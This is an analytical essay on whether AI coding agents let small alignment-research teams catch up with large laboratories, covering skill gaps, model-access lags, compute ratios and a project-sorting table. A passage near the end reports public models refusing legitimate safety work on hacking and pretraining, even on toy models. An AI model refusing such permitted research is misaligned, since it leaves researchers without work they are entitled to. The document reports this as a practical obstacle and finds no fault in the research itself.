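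Greenblatt reports that people at AI companies also use agents for tasks they lack the skills for, so small teams aren't the only ones to benefit. But AI companies have fewer skill gaps to fill. People outside software jobs succeeded with Claude Code nearly as often as programmers did, so agents can supply a good deal of ordinary coding skill.

A similar argument applies to infrastructure. A commenter on *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* had already tuned a research set-up until its feedback loops were quite tight. Further improvement would come more from personally building better infrastructure and search methods than from handing work to agents. If that is typical, teams with poor infrastructure have the most to gain from agents, and laboratories have had years to build theirs.

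Large organisations also have more steps that agents don't speed up, such as the code review that became a bottleneck at Anthropic, while three people who sit together need less coordination. Anthropic writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000. But the larger company can buy the same agents, so small teams could get more done without narrowing the gap.

A team that uses an agent for work none of its members can do will also have trouble telling whether the agent did it properly. The team can now run an eight-GPU job, for example, but it can't fully trust the result. To check it, the team would need a known result to reproduce or someone outside the team to review the work.

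These arguments fit projects in which engineering takes most of the time and an ordinary computer or a modest GPU budget is enough. Examples are fine-tuning small open models, reproducing a published result before building on it, writing a second implementation of a main experiment, and testing released models through their public interface. The arguments also apply to interpretability work on open models, though less clearly, because agents have handled its specialised libraries badly.

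### The case for equal gains

Small teams and large laboratories can both buy Claude Code and Codex, and good ways of using them don't stay private for long. Epoch AI examined whether AI companies with little compute can keep up by copying those with a lot, and noted that copying works in both directions. The large companies read the academic literature, and researchers move both ways. The same should be true of working methods. If the invented team publishes a harness for fine-tuning experiments, a laboratory's safety group can use it the next day and has more GPUs to run it on.

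The available evidence also suggests that the type of work matters more than the type of employer. Braun lowered his forecast when his team moved from toy models to real ones, and a laboratory group making the same move would presumably have to lower its forecast too. Braun thinks the amount of work agents can take over depends mostly on how conceptual or empirical it is, and that research on the risks of advanced AI is mainly short of good ideas. If he is right, agents leave the hardest part of the work to people in both small teams and laboratories.

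Even the laboratories' better models may not give them much of an advantage in ordinary coding. Hua found little change when developers had to switch from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. That study could easily have missed an effect, but a public model is plausibly good enough for everyday scripts.

Equal gains seem most likely in projects that depend on judgement. Choosing what to study, writing the rule for unwanted answers, designing an evaluation that captures the original worry, and reading transcripts all take human attention. Agents help a little with each, and the help doesn't depend much on who employs the person. In the formula, β is small for these projects, so a large increase in code produces a small gain. If coding takes 20% of the time, writing 8 times as much code gives a 1.5x gain.

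### The case for widening

Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, argues that outside safety researchers may fall far behind because the laboratories will have better models than they sell. Nardo expects public models to lag the best internal ones by three to six months. In the past such a lag cost outsiders little, because successive models were similar. If progress accelerates, the same lag costs more each year. To illustrate, Nardo takes the gain in software research from a forecast by the AI Futures Project, and compares the newest models with models three or six months older:

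| Date in the forecast | Newest internal models | Three months older | Six months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8x | about 2x | about 1.5x |
| February 2029 | 84x | 9x | 3.3x |
| May 2029 | 1,700x | 84x | 9x |

In June 2028, a three-month lead is worth a factor of about 1.4. That would cancel the small team's advantage from doing more coding, which was also about 1.4 (4 / 2.83) in the worked comparison. A six-month lead, worth a factor of nearly 1.9, would make the ratio rise instead of fall. By February 2029, a three-month lead is worth a factor of 9, and no change to a small team's own workflow would make up for that.

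The later rows depend entirely on the forecast, which assumes that AI progress becomes explosive. Nardo also expects the table to exaggerate the gap, since outsiders tend to do work that AI speeds up less than software research. The June 2028 row deserves the most attention because it shows that an ordinary lead is enough to undo a plausible advantage.

Nardo thought that refusals by public models would do little to widen the gap, but several people who replied had already run into them. One, who works on AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its users), wrote that the restrictions on hacking had recently been a huge issue, including on Opus 4.8. Another found Fable unusable for any work involving pretraining, even on toy models. A third, who took care to phrase requests neutrally, had used Fable on small language models for about two million tokens without a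 refusal. These reports are few and come from the first weeks after a release, and companies often adjust such filters. Still, unpredictable refusals make a model less useful to a small team than you would expect from its benchmark scores.

The most worrying possibility comes from the compute that agents themselves use. In the worked comparison, the laboratory has 25 times the labour because it employs 25 times as many people. If an agent could do everything a researcher does, a team's labour would be the number of agents it could afford to run, and the laboratory would have 1,000 times as much of that. With Greenblatt's weights the ratio becomes

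1,000^0.55 × 1,000^0.45 = 1,000

up from 131. The result is the same for small models, where the ratio started at 36, because the weights always sum to 1. Today's agents are far from this. On questions without a score they still need people, and people are the input in which the laboratory's lead is smallest. But every research task that agents take over completely moves some of the comparison from staff to compute. A small team gains the most while agents are good enough to replace a missing engineer and not good enough to replace the researcher.

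In practice, a lab's safety group has to share the company's compute with everyone else. At Anthropic, safety work received about 6% of research compute in the one week the company described. This lowers the 1,000, though probably not to anywhere near 25.

Outside teams can't do some projects, however fast they work. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, told Axios that public release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm", since laboratories use their models internally first. Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training. Only the laboratory has those versions, so an outside team needs its cooperation to begin. One person who replied to Nardo considers access for studying a model, such as fine-tuning it or seeing its internal activity, about as important as access for speeding up research.

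The gap is likely to widen in work on the newest proprietary models, comparisons between stages of training, fine-tuning of large models, and automated searches whose results improve with more GPUs.

### Sorting a team's own projects

No study has compared speed gains in small and large alignment teams, so the following table is based on the arguments and calculations above. It shows which way the ratio of output would probably move over the next year or so.

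| Project | Main limit | Ratio of laboratory to small team |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning small open models, reproducing results | Engineering hours | Falls |
| Interpretability tools for open models | Engineering hours and rare skills | Falls if someone can check the code |
| Defining a problem, designing an evaluation | Judgement | Stays about the same |
| Agent-run search for a better score, small models | Tokens and a reliable score | Stays about the same, then rises |
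| Sweeps on large open models | Compute | Rises |
| Studying unreleased models or stages of training | Access | Rises, or the team can't start |

The fourth row is the hardest to judge. Almost any funded team can afford the $312 search of about 30 methods, which lets small teams test many more methods than before. But a laboratory can try 3,000, and the value of the extra 2,970 depends on how precise the score is. If the score is noisy, most of the apparent improvement from the larger search will be luck, and the small team loses little by stopping early. The larger search gives the laboratory a real advantage when the score is precise.

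A project can also change rows partway through. The invented team's first sweep is in the top row, where agents help it most. If it finds emergent misalignment in small models, reviewers will probably ask whether the effect also occurs in large ones, and the team will need the $3,600 sweep. If reviewers ask about the newest proprietary models, it will need a laboratory's permission. The team could plan for this by choosing questions whose answers would matter even if they applied only to small models, or by finding a partner with more compute before it has its first result.
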